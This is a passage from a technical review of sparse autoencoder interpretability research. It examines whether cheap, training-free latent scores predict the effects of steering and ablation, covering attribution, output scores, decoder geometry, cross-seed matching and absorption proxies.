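What a latent does to the output depends on the layers after the SAE, and most training-free scores use no information about those layers. If someone replaced all of them, the activations at the SAE's layer would stay the same, so the SAE would still fit and its alignment scores, c_dec and firing frequencies would not change. But the output may then depend on entirely different latents. Among the scores described so far, the clearest exceptions are Liu and Deng's projections, which use some of the later weights.

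*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) concludes that closing this gap requires an intervention, "not another measurement of the same representation". *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) likewise argues that a latent's activations can't establish that the latent contributes to the output.

One response is to record the network's outputs along with its activations and look for latents whose firing predicts the output. Researchers often choose latents for steering this way. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) argue in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that even this extra information doesn't generally determine what an intervention will do.

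### Three networks that fit the same data

Suppose activations have two entries, and in all the recorded data the two are equal: (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). A latent has encoder row and decoder column (1, 0), so it fires at a strength equal to the first entry. Three networks turn the activation (x₁, x₂) into an output in different ways:

| Output | On the recorded data | At (2, 2), after adding (1, 0) | At (2, 2), after ablating the latent |
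|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2x₂ − x₁ | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 4 |

In all three networks, the latent's firing strength has a correlation of 1 with the output. Yet steering raises the output in the first network, does nothing in the second and lowers it in the third. Other mixtures of x₁ and x₂ would fit the data equally well and could give a steering effect of any size, in either direction. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the networks, because their outputs differ only when x₁ and x₂ are unequal.

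Guo and colleagues prove this in general. Let V be the set of directions we can build from differences between recorded activations, which in the example is the diagonal line. If any part of the average edit lies outside V, we can add a term to the network's response that is zero on all the data but has any slope we choose along that part. Every correlation, significance test and mutual information score stays the same, while the edit's effect can take any value, positive or negative. The proof allows any such term, so it applies only if nothing else is known about the later layers.

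For steering at the last token, Guo and colleagues found that the median share of the edit's length outside V was between 99.94% and 99.97% in four language models. Much of this result comes from the small samples. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most 11 prompts per group. The differences between 11 activations span at most ten dimensions. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would typically have 99.8% of its length outside any given ten-dimensional subspace. They acknowledge that a small span in the sample doesn't mean that activations in general vary in only a few directions.

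With millions of varied tokens, activations would probably vary at least slightly in every direction, and the proof would no longer apply. An SAE trained only on the three activations in the example would also probably learn the column (0.71, 0.71), and steering along that column stays on the diagonal, where all three networks give the same output. The argument is therefore strongest when someone takes an SAE trained on a broad corpus and uses a few dozen prompts to pick latents for one behaviour. It also applies to some extent to very strong edits. If a latent never fires above 5 and someone steers it to 50, we can predict little about the result from the data unless the network's response continues in the same way far outside the observed range.

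### Predicted and actual changes

Even where the data could determine an edit's effect, a simple correlation may predict it badly. Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE per model and tasks such as naming a country's capital or subtracting two-digit numbers. For each latent, they took the inner product of its decoder column with the last token's activation and fitted a line predicting the log-probability of the correct answer from this value. They multiplied the line's slope by the size of an edit to get the probe-implied change, the effect expected if the association were causal. They then made the edit and measured the realized change.

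In one test, they picked the ten latents per task with the steepest slopes and steered each by a small amount on new prompts. At the median, the slope was about 130 to 400 times the actual effect per unit of steering, depending on the model. The slope had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of the latents.

Picking the steepest slopes makes overestimates more likely, although they estimated the slopes again on the new prompts. They also tested latents chosen by FDFI, a statistic that measures how much each latent helps predict the output, adjusting for correlations between latents. For these latents, the median ratio of the network's local response to steering to the estimated slope was only 2.8% to 4.6%. Noise in the estimated slopes explains only part of this gap, since noise alone gave median ratios of 7% to 23% in simulations where the true slope equalled the true response.

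The gap has three possible sources:

- The network's response may be curved, so a straight line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the network's response at any one of them.
- Other parts of the activation may vary along with the latent and be the real cause of the output. This is what happens in the second network in the table.
- In an ablation, the size of the edit depends on how strongly the latent fires, and the network may be more sensitive to the latent on exactly those prompts where it fires most.

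The first two were each at least about half as large as the slope. The third is zero for steering, where the edit is the same on every prompt, and made up only 2% to 11% of the total for ablation.

When single latents were ablated, the change predicted by the probe had the same sign as the actual change in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is worse than guessing, partly because the probe used only the last token, so a latent that fired only on earlier tokens had a predicted change of zero, which counted as wrong. Probes that averaged over all tokens fixed most of this problem but still overstated the effects of ablation, typically by a factor of 3 to 18.

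### Gradients as a middle route

The argument rules out predicting an intervention's effect from activations alone, or from activations and the outputs recorded with them. It doesn't rule out scores that use the network's later weights. It applies only partly to Liu and Deng's vocabulary projection, which uses the unembedding matrix but skips every layer between the latent and that matrix. A gradient includes those layers too.

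Let F be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of "Paris", and let g be its gradient with respect to the activation. The gradient gives the rate at which F changes as each entry of the activation changes. First-order attribution uses it to estimate the effect of an edit:

effect of steering by α ≈ α (d_i · g)

effect of ablation ≈ −z_i (d_i · g)

If a latent fires on several tokens, its total ablation estimate is the sum of the estimates for each token. In the example, the gradients of the three networks are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2). Their inner products with the column (1, 0) are 1, 0 and −1, which are the correct effects of steering by one unit.

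Attribution takes one forward and one backward pass through the network per prompt. Scoring every latent then takes only inner products between the gradient and the decoder columns. For 100 passages, that means 100 forward and 100 backward passes, while ablating each latent of a large dictionary separately takes millions. However, each gradient is computed for one chosen output. A latent with no effect on "Paris" may have a large effect on another word, and checking that word takes another backward pass.

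In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, Gemma 2 9B is given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first raised this only to 0.353. Ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit was only a quarter as large. Attribution predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, but across the full set of single-latent ablations, attribution still predicted the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases.

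Attribution is almost certain to predict the effects of very small edits, because a gradient is by definition accurate for small enough changes. In the test with the steepest slopes, attribution matched the steering effects almost perfectly, but the steering typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. In a stricter test, which steered the latents chosen by FDFI by an amount equal to each latent's highest recorded activation, the estimate was wrong by more than half its own size in 4% to 24% of cases, depending on the model. At five times that amount, it was wrong by this much in 65% to 74% of cases.

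Attribution also becomes less accurate with larger edits when it is used to identify which of FDFI's candidate latents has the largest steering effect per unit. It ranked the right latent first in all 28 combinations of model and task for small edits, in 16 at the highest recorded activation, and in 5 at five times that level. Random choice would succeed in about 3.

Curvature can even make attribution worse than the probe. Suppose the activation is a single number, 0 or 2 equally often, and the output is x²/4. Ablation sets the activation to zero, which lowers the output from 1 to 0 half the time, for an average change of −0.5. The gradient at 2 is 1, so attribution predicts a drop of 2 there and an average change of −1. The straight line through the two data points has a slope of 0.5, and multiplying it by the average edit of −1 gives the correct answer. (This is one of Guo and colleagues'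 own examples, which they use to show that the probe and the attribution differ.)

It also matters which function one differentiates. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from SAE latents in GPT-2, then used three standard attribution methods to find which latents mattered to the classifiers. For the nonlinear classifier, the methods agreed fairly well with each other (Spearman correlations of 0.42 to 0.80). However, their scores correlated only weakly with the size of the measured steering effects (0.20 to 0.28) and didn't predict the direction of those effects. This is a reason not to treat agreement between attribution methods as causal evidence, but it doesn't test gradients through the network, because the methods explained the classifier and not GPT-2's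 own output.

### Latents that detect and latents that steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate the input that makes a latent fire from its effect on the output. For each latent, they use the vocabulary projection to list the 20 tokens that it should promote most. The input score measures how often the latent fires on tokens from this list. They collect up to 100 sentences on which it fires strongly, take the token with the strongest firing in each, and compute

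S_in = (number of these tokens on the list) / (number of these tokens)

where repeated tokens count once.

The output score comes from an intervention. They give the network the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer strongly with the latent. They then find the listed token that ranks highest in the network's prediction. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, they compute

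P = (1 − r/|V|) p

S_out = P(with steering) − P(without steering)

For a token near the top of the ranking, the factor in brackets is almost 1, so S_out is close to the increase in probability. The score needs only one short forward pass per latent, but it is still a causal evaluation, not a training-free score.

They sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Few had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, latents tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. A layer 8 latent for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". A layer 22 latent for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence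 about a girl's hair.

The input score compares a latent's firings with the tokens it should promote, so a latent can score low and still fire in a clear pattern. For example, a latent that fired only on "New" and promoted only "York" would get an input score of zero. The result therefore shows that latents seldom fire on the same words they promote, which is a narrower claim than saying that they either detect or steer.

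To see whether the output score helps with steering, Arad and colleagues used AxBench, a benchmark in which a judge model rates steered text for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the intended concept. The combined score runs from 0 to 2. They tested latents from two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as AxBench originally reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
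| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only latents with an output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking in the prompt, as AxBench originally reported it | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, which is correct compared with AxBench's published figures. But their own unfiltered run scored much higher than those figures, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or the judge is unstable. Compared with that run, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages leave out concepts whose latents failed the test, so they don't show how well one can steer toward an arbitrary concept.

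*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* cites earlier studies in which steering effects varied with the prompt and sometimes went against the intended direction. An output score from one neutral prompt can't show this. The sign of the edit also matters. In a toy model, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measured zero steering effect for a direction that did matter, because the code had pushed it the wrong way and a ReLU removed the result. An intervention measures the effect of one particular edit, so a poorly chosen edit can make an important latent look inert.

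### Does the output score matter?

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got good steering results while relying much less on the output score. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking and law, whose users had tagged each post by topic. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens on which the latent fired predicted the tag, using a version of F1 (which combines precision and recall) adjusted for how common the tag is. They then removed latents with an output score below 0.001 and kept the 50 best matches.

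On AxBench, the latents they chose from several forums steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Leaving out the output score made the results only slightly worse. This surprised them, because the remaining steps choose each latent only by where it fires.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Jørgensen and Hansen used a threshold of 0.001, and at that threshold Arad and colleagues also found modest gains of 0.08 and 0.03. Their large gain at layer 20 required a threshold of 0.1, which Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test.

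The set-ups also differ in ways that would make the filter less useful to Jørgensen and Hansen:

- Arad and colleagues started with AxBench's ready-made pairs of concepts and latents, many of which may have been poor matches. Jørgensen and Hansen searched a dictionary of 131,000 latents for the best match to a human tag, so they had fewer bad pairs left to remove.
- Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each latent, from 100 to 575. A latent with a weak effect at the fixed strength used for the output score may still steer well when pushed harder.
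- Jørgensen and Hansen added back the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Arad and colleagues' equations replace the activation with the edited reconstruction, which can damage the text even if the latent is a good one.

The best evidence for choosing latents by where they fire comes from a further comparison, in which Jørgensen and Hansen gave both their selected latents and a random set the existing labels from Neuronpedia. The selected latents steered better even without the output score, so better labels can't be the whole explanation. However, Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned the method using steering results at layer 32, so it relied on some causal information. The method also worked at layer 17, which they had kept out of the tuning. It didn't work well on Llama 3.1 8B, so the finding may not extend far beyond Gemma.

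### Screening doesn't require identification

Proponents of scores that require no retraining or ablation can accept the whole mathematical argument, because it shows only that some possible network would make a given score misleading, not that trained networks usually do. A score that correlates with latents' effects can be useful for choosing which latents to test, even if it can't establish the effect of any particular one. Guo and colleagues agree that scores based on activations remain useful for finding candidates.

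Suppose 1% of a dictionary's 65,536 latents, or about 655, have a large effect on some behaviour, and half of these are in the top tenth by a score computed without ablation. Ablating that tenth would find about 328 of them, compared with about 66 in a random tenth. The score would be a bad basis for claims about any one latent, since 95% of the latents in that tenth would have no large effect, but it would make the search for those that do five times as efficient.

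Guo and colleagues' own results give this reply some support. They used six rules to choose up to ten latents per task, ablated each set on new prompts and measured the average change in the answer's log-probability, in standard deviations:

| Rule for choosing the latents | Average size of the effect |
|---|---|
| First-order attribution | 1.07 |
| FDFI | 0.58 |
| Difference in average activation between high and low outputs | 0.35 |
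| Rank test | 0.14 |
| Correlation with the output | 0.12 |
| Slope of the probe | 0.01 |

Attribution did best, as expected of a rule that picks the set with the largest predicted effect. FDFI uses only activations and outputs, but it got an effect more than half as large as attribution's. It did better than attribution on Gemma 2 2B, and the overall difference between the two could be due to the choice of tasks. FDFI found candidates worth testing, but it was no better than chance at ranking the one with the largest steering effect first.

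The low scores for correlation and slope show that not every association is good enough for screening. Testing whether a score works requires interventions on at least a sample of latents. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) proposes such a test for decoder geometry. Its reasoning is that steering is never perfectly targeted, because a push along one decoder column also moves the activation along any column that points in a similar direction. If so, a latent whose decoder column is similar to many others should be harder to steer cleanly, and one could predict this from the decoder before running any edits.

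## Whether cheap scores predict what a single latent does

*Look Before You Steer* leaves the cleanness of steering to later work and measures its cost, meaning how hard one has to push before the network's behaviour changes. For latent i, with decoder column d_i, the cost is

α*_i = min {α : B(α, i) − B(0) ≥ 0.10}

Here B(0) is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the network refuses to answer, and B(α, i) is the share it refuses after the experimenter adds α d_i to its activations. If the network refuses 30% of the prompts at first, 38% at α = 2 and 41% at α = 3, then α* is 3.

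The main predictor is neighbour density,

ν_i = (1/50) Σ_{j ∈ N(i)} cos(d_i, d_j)

where N(i) holds the 50 latents whose decoder columns lie closest to d_i. The paper also tries the cosine with the single closest column. Both come from the decoder alone. Among 16,384 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, neighbour density would be about 0.06. The latents tested on layer 20 of that model averaged 0.19, so their neighbourhoods are much more crowded than chance would make them.

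Crowded latents should be easier to steer, because pushing along one also moves the activation along similar columns. At a density of 0.2, a push of strength 3 shifts the activation by about 0.6 along each of the 50 neighbours. If those neighbours also promote refusal, these shifts strengthen the effect. An isolated latent needs a larger α because it lacks this contribution.

Neighbour density can't itself change the effect of steering, because the steered network doesn't use the dictionary. It receives only the vector α d_i. Deleting all 50 neighbours from the SAE would lower the density but leave the effect of that vector unchanged. Any link between density and steering must therefore have another cause. Perhaps training places many columns where activations vary in many related ways, and the later layers tend to be sensitive to the same directions.

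On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the paper averages the decoder columns of the selected latents to get a refusal direction. The neighbours of easily steered latents had a mean cosine of 0.129 with this direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of latents that were hard to steer. This is some evidence that neighbours help steering. But if a latent's own column points toward refusal, its neighbours' columns probably do too, and pushing along that column would raise refusals without any help from the neighbours. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing latents whose own columns are equally close to the refusal direction.

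### The results, and the latents behind them

The paper ranked the latents in each dictionary by how much more often they fire on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and kept the top 300. It then ran a causal check, similar to the output score, and dropped latents that barely changed the network's next-token probabilities. This left 75 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 100 in each of the other Gemma conditions. On Llama 3.1 8B, all 300 passed.

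The correlations therefore describe latents that had already passed an intervention test. In an unfiltered dictionary, latents about cooking would presumably have little effect on refusal, however many neighbours each had. Neighbour density might help decide which of the latents that passed to try first, but these results don't show that it could replace the test.

The experimenters tried strengths from 0.25 to 20. Some latents never raised refusals by ten points, so their α* is censored, meaning we know only that it is above 20. The table gives Spearman correlations between neighbour density and log α*, once excluding the censored latents and once including them, tied at the highest rank. The AUROC is for separating latents with an α* of 3 or less from those with a higher α*.

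| Model and layer | Dictionary | Latents (censored) | ρ without censored | ρ with all | AUROC | Cross-validated R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 20 | 16K | 100 (12) | −0.288 | −0.206 | 0.610 | 0.068 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 20 | 65K | 100 (11) | −0.435 | −0.394 | 0.686 | −0.005 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 22 | 16K | 100 (27) | −0.512 | −0.222 | 0.736 | 0.047 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 24 | 16K | 100 (not given) | −0.125 | −0.149 | – | – |
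| Gemma 2 9B, 20 | 16K | 75 (2) | −0.546 | −0.523 | 0.822 | 0.025 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 36 | 16K | 100 (46) | −0.327 | −0.258 | 0.723 | −0.698 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 15 | 131K | 300 (0) | −0.188 | −0.188 | 0.653 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 23 | 131K | 300 (0) | −0.220 | −0.220 | – | – |

On layer 15 of Llama, the closest-neighbour cosine did better than density, with a correlation of −0.266. If the quantities were normally distributed, a random pair of latents would fall in the predicted order about 59% of the time at that correlation, and about 69% of the time at −0.546, the best result in the table.

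The weakest results are in the last column of the table, which gives cross-validated R², the share of the variation in log α* that a model explains on latents it wasn't fitted to. It is negative if the model does worse than always guessing the average. R² never exceeded 0.07, even with both geometric measures and a co-activation score as inputs. The paper attributes this to the coarse grid of strengths. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with the smaller dictionary, 87 of the 88 uncensored latents had an α* of 2, 3 or 5. But those values are almost evenly spaced on a log scale, so the grid should reduce the rank correlation about as much as R². Small samples may matter more. Either way, one could use these results to decide which latents to try first, but not to choose a steering strength.

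### What the missing latents do to the correlation

On layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, the correlation is −0.222 with the 27 censored latents included and −0.512 without them. These latents are the hardest to steer, so if isolation makes steering hard, they should be among the most isolated. If they were no more or less crowded than the rest, including them would give a correlation of about −0.28. The actual correlation is slightly weaker, so geometry did not identify the latents for which a warning would have been most useful.

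The results for layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B support the theory better. There the same calculation gives about −0.10, and the actual correlation with all latents included is −0.258, so the 46 censored latents seem to have been more isolated than the others. Censoring hardly affects the result for layer 20 of the 9B model, since only two latents are missing.

The paper also concludes that the signal fades near the end of the network. In Gemma 2 2B, this pattern comes largely from leaving latents out. With all latents included, the correlations on layers 20, 22 and 24 are nearly flat, at −0.21, −0.22 and −0.15. There is no reliable result for layer 24, because the same steering strengths amounted to a much larger push there and the network's output became incoherent.

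It is unclear whether geometry works better in larger models. The paper suggests it does after comparing layer 20 in both models, but that layer is 77% of the way through the 2B model and only 48% of the way through the 9B model. On layer 22, the 2B model's correlation excluding censored latents is nearly as strong as the 9B model's best.

### Measuring refusal

A keyword search for phrases such as "I cannot" was used to identify refusals. In a check of 160 answers against an independent judge, the search was almost always right when it flagged a refusal, but it found only 57.5% of the refusals. At a strength of 20, its results matched the judge's half the time.

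The paper argues that these errors weaken the measured correlations, so the true relationship is probably stronger. That would follow if the search missed refusals at random, but it mostly missed answers that declined without a stock phrase, such as those objecting that a question perpetuates a stereotype. A latent that produces this kind of refusal would seem to need a high steering strength even if a low one works. If the latents for stock phrases are also the crowded ones, the errors would strengthen the measured correlation instead.

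The paper's baseline was to steer each latent at a strength of 1 and use the change in refusals to predict α*. With the larger dictionary on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, this gave a correlation of −0.34, weaker than the −0.44 from neighbour density. This may not show that geometry predicts better than an intervention, because the changes in refusals at a strength of 1 probably contained a good deal of noise. With the smaller dictionary on the same layer, no latent reached the ten-point threshold below a strength of 2, and in pilot runs different wordings of the prompts moved the refusal rate by 3 to 4 points.

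Co-activation, the average correlation between a latent's firing strengths and those of the latents it most often fires with, added nothing reliable. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, it had a correlation of +0.33 with a latent's measured effect, but 59 of the 75 latents never fired on the 99 prompts used to compute co-activation, so their scores were zero by construction. Among the 16 that did fire, there was no significant relation. The number that never fired is strange because the prompts came from the same pool that the paper used to select latents by how often they fire. Perhaps the two steps treated firings within a prompt differently. On Llama, the correlations were significant but small, at −0.12 and −0.13.

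### Qwen, where the sign reverses

On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, neighbour density correlated at +0.275 with how hard a latent was to steer, over all 113 latents. The whole effect came from the 15 censored latents, which never reached the threshold and tended to have crowded neighbourhoods. Without them, the correlation was about 0.01.

*Look Before You Steer* describes this as geometry predicting whether a latent can be steered at all, but not how much strength it takes. That is accurate, but the relationship on Qwen is the reverse of the one on Gemma, so anyone who used the Gemma results to pick crowded latents on Qwen would have picked more of the ones that failed.

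The paper's main explanation is that BatchTopK's batch-wide competition separates decoder geometry from function. But the Llama SAEs were also trained with BatchTopK, and their correlations were negative like Gemma's. The paper also suggests that the Qwen SAE's training left out certain activations with very large norms, which would have made its decoder more uniform. Unlike the first explanation, this could account for the difference between the Qwen and Llama SAEs, but nobody has tested it.

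### Easy to steer is not the same as clean

Even a perfect predictor of α* would not tell us whether a latent with a low α* is a good one. The experiments covered only one behaviour, refusal, and only increases in it. A latent could raise refusals at low strength because it also shifts many unrelated things, and a crowded decoder neighbourhood is a reason to suspect this.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, directly measured the side effects of steering. For 300 latents in each of four models, Duan added one unit of the latent's decoder column at the last token of many texts and recorded two outcomes. Stability is the average cosine between the change in the logits on each text and the mean change over all texts, so it is 1 if steering always changes the logits in the same direction. Collateral change is the number of latents, out of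 a fixed panel in a later layer's SAE, whose firing strength changed by more than 0.05.

In GPT-2 small, steering latents with more crowded decoder directions tended to cause more collateral change (correlation +0.466, using a crowding measure much like neighbour density). In Pythia 70M, more crowded latents tended to be less stable (−0.360). Crowding predicted that a smaller push would reach the threshold in different models, so we can't say that the same latents both need smaller pushes and cause more collateral change. But the two findings are consistent, since a push that spreads along many directions would reach a threshold sooner and disturb more on the way.

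Part of the correlation in GPT-2 could come from effect size, because a latent that moves the output further will also disturb more latents. To check this, Duan used geometry to pick 32 latents predicted to be clean and 32 predicted to be messy, with similar expected effects, and steered them on new texts. The clean group had a stability of 0.610, compared with 0.538 for the messy group, and disturbed 3.49 latents per unit of effect, compared with 4.01. The difference in stability remained significant under every correction for multiple tests, but the difference in disturbed latents remained significant under only some of them.

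The same procedure on Gemma 2 2B showed no reliable difference in either outcome. The best single predictor in that model was the length of the encoder row, while for collateral change in Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 70M it was the size of the decoder column's direct effect on the logits. A combination of many statistics that take little compute predicted side effects better than firing frequency did in all four models, but someone with a new model would first have to steer a few hundred latents to learn which statistics to use.

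### Whether matching latents have matching effects

Refusal rates and side effects each reduce an intervention to a single number. A stricter comparison is to look at everything an ablation changes in the output and check whether ablating a latent with similar weights in another SAE changes the same things. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, made this comparison on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn an image into one vector per patch. The comparison requires a second SAE, so it doesn't test a training-free score, but it does show how much one can infer about an ablation from encoder rows and decoder columns.

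Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings. For every two SAEs in a setting, a matching algorithm paired their latents one to one to maximize the sum of the cosines between paired decoder columns. (MCS is looser, since several latents may share the same best match.) Li then took 128 latents from each SAE and their partners in the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

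For each pair, Li ablated one latent and recorded the change δ in the model's output over all patches, then ablated its partner in the original activations and recorded the change δ′. The output error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

with both sums taken over 500 images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, so the two changes may differ by up to half the size of the first. If the partner's ablation has the right effect at half the strength, the pair just passes. If the effects are equally large but perpendicular, ε is 2.

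| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in the SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Average latents firing per patch | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass | 12% | 41% | 70% |
| Wrong predictions from two cosines, of 2,560 | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Wrong predictions from recorded activations, of 2,560 | 34 | 23 | 34 |

Even 12% is far above chance. When Li shuffled the partners among the sampled latents, none of 4,608 pairs passed. The pass rate rises as fewer latents fire per patch, but the model, layer and dictionary size also change, so three settings aren't enough to tell which of these causes the rise.

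Li used the weights to predict the outcome, counting a pair as a pass if its decoder columns had a cosine of at least 0.96 and its encoder rows had a cosine of at least 0.71. Li chose these cutoffs on a separate setting. On layer 6 of DINOv2, the rule was wrong 57 times, compared with 304 for calling every pair a failure. Most of its mistakes were passing pairs that it rejected. Its pass predictions were right at least 98% of the time in all three settings.

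Confirming a match takes a very high cosine. On layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed. No pair with either cosine at or below 0.7 passed in any of the three settings, so a cosine that low can rule out a match.

### What the encoder row adds

Li's main comparison doesn't include a rule that uses only the decoder cosine. The closest evidence is a sanity check in which Li copied an SAE, left its decoder columns in place, and moved the encoder rows and biases to different latents, so every latent and its copy had a decoder cosine of 1. None of the 640 pairs tested in each setting passed, so a rule based on the decoder alone would have been wrong about every pair.

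This proves that the decoder cosine can fail completely, but trained SAEs don't have scrambled encoder rows. Among ordinary pairs, higher decoder cosines went with lower output errors, and a rule with a suitable decoder cutoff might have done fairly well. We know the encoder matters in principle, but not how many of the 2,560 predictions it improved.

A formula in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* explains why it should matter. If we approximate everything after the SAE by one fixed linear map J, the similarity between the effects of ablating latents i and j is

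s = ρ_act · cos(J d_i, J d_j)

where ρ_act, between 0 and 1, measures how similarly the two latents fire. If they mostly fire on different inputs and ρ_act is 0.3, their effects can't be more than 0.3 similar, even with identical decoder columns. The encoder rows and biases determine when each latent fires, and comparing the rows is a cheap way to estimate ρ_act.

With recorded activations, one doesn't have to estimate it. Li's other rule compares what the two latents add to the activations at the layer where the ablation takes place. The error at that layer is

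1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' firing strengths over all patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. For a pair with equal strengths and a decoder cosine of 0.96, ρ must be at least 0.91 for the error to be 0.25 or less. This rule made fewer mistakes than the two cosines in every setting. Li added it after seeing the main results, but the advantage held on new images and on a second sample of latents. It took 0.010 seconds per pair on layer 6 of DINOv2, against 1.081 seconds for running the later layers.

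A version of the rule with c set to 1, which ignores the decoder columns once it has the pairs, also did better than the two cosines. On new images it was wrong on 33, 54 and 37 pairs, against 65, 56 and 81. For pairs that a decoder comparison has already picked, firing patterns seem to contain most of the remaining information.

One exception remained after every recheck. Two latents in the half-width SAE add almost the same vectors at their own layer, with an error of 0.178, but the error at the output is 0.451 because later layers amplify the small difference. One such pair isn't much of a practical problem, but it shows why comparing contributions at the edited layer can't fully replace an ablation.

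These results also limit what the alignment score's correlation with MCS can show. A latent and its close match by decoder direction in a second SAE may have different effects when ablated.

### A firing-based proxy for absorption

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "absorption" differently from the rest of this literature. In the mammal and pig example, the general latent does not fire where a specific one fires instead. In *HiPACE*, absorption means that a direction shared by a whole family replaces the separate latents of its members, so that there is one "fruit" latent instead of separate latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear".

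Their theory predicts when this saves the SAE anything. Let v be the family's shared direction, and let each member be v + βr_i, where the r_i are perpendicular to v and to each other, and all have length one. Suppose k members are present at once and every active latent costs λ. Separate latents reconstruct the activation exactly, at a cost of kλ. A single latent for v costs λ but misses the individual parts, which adds an error of β²k. The shared latent is cheaper when

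λ > β²k / (k − 1)

With β² = 0.5 and three members present, the threshold is 0.75. Families with low thresholds should collapse first, so threshold and amount of collapse should be negatively correlated across families.

To test this in a real SAE, Zhang and colleagues took 50 families of nouns, each with 4 to 10 members, from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They ran sentences containing one member at a time through Pythia 160M and noted which layer 6 latent fired most strongly. Their proxy for collapse is the largest share of a family's sentences that have the same strongest latent. It is 1 if the same latent is strongest for every member, and computing it requires only recorded activations.

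Each sentence contains one member of the family, and with k = 1 the shared latent never gives a net benefit. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated each threshold using K, the number of members in the family, instead of k. Before running the test, they decided that a Spearman correlation of −0.6 or lower would count as success and anything above −0.3 as failure. The correlation was +0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from +0.13 to +0.62.

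Most of this correlation comes from family size, which affects both the threshold and the proxy score. The factor K/(K − 1) in the threshold is 1.33 for a family of four and 1.11 for a family of ten. The proxy's floor also falls as families grow. Even when nothing has collapsed and every member has its own latent, the most frequent winner gets at least 1/K of the sentences, which is 0.25 for a family of four and 0.10 for a family of ten. Larger families therefore tend to have lower thresholds and lower proxy scores, regardless of the SAE.

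Adjusting for family size reduced the correlation to +0.14 in one analysis, and subtracting the 1/K floor brought it close to zero in another. Neither adjustment produced the strong negative correlation that the theory required. The explanation also doesn't carry over well to a second test on Pythia 410M, where the correlation was +0.49. The paper contradicts itself about that test, stating both that adjusting for family size changed the result by at most 0.05 and that it eliminated the signal.

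### Why encoder-decoder agreement didn't explain the failure

Another possible cause was a mismatch between encoder and decoder. If a family's winning latent detects one direction and writes another, knowing which latent wins on a word might reveal little about the dictionary's structure. Zhang and colleagues computed the cosine between the encoder row and decoder column of each family's most frequent winner. The cosines averaged 0.94 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.99, so there was little mismatch. Adjusting for the cosines left the correlation at +0.43.

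The cosine was related to the proxy. Winners with a larger encoder-decoder mismatch tended to win a smaller share of their family's sentences, with a correlation of −0.47. But this variation didn't explain the wrong sign, and family size accounted for about two thirds of it. The result is discouraging for using encoder-decoder agreement as a check on absorption, because the proxy was invalid even though the latents looked well matched.

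After the failure, Zhang and colleagues developed a different measure, computed from the decoder. It is the similarity between a family's shared direction and the dictionary, minus the average similarity for the family's members. They chose the measure's details on the original 50 families, then applied it unchanged to new ones. Its correlation with the predicted threshold was −0.605 on layer 6 and −0.914 on layer 11, and randomly assembled families didn't reproduce the correlation.

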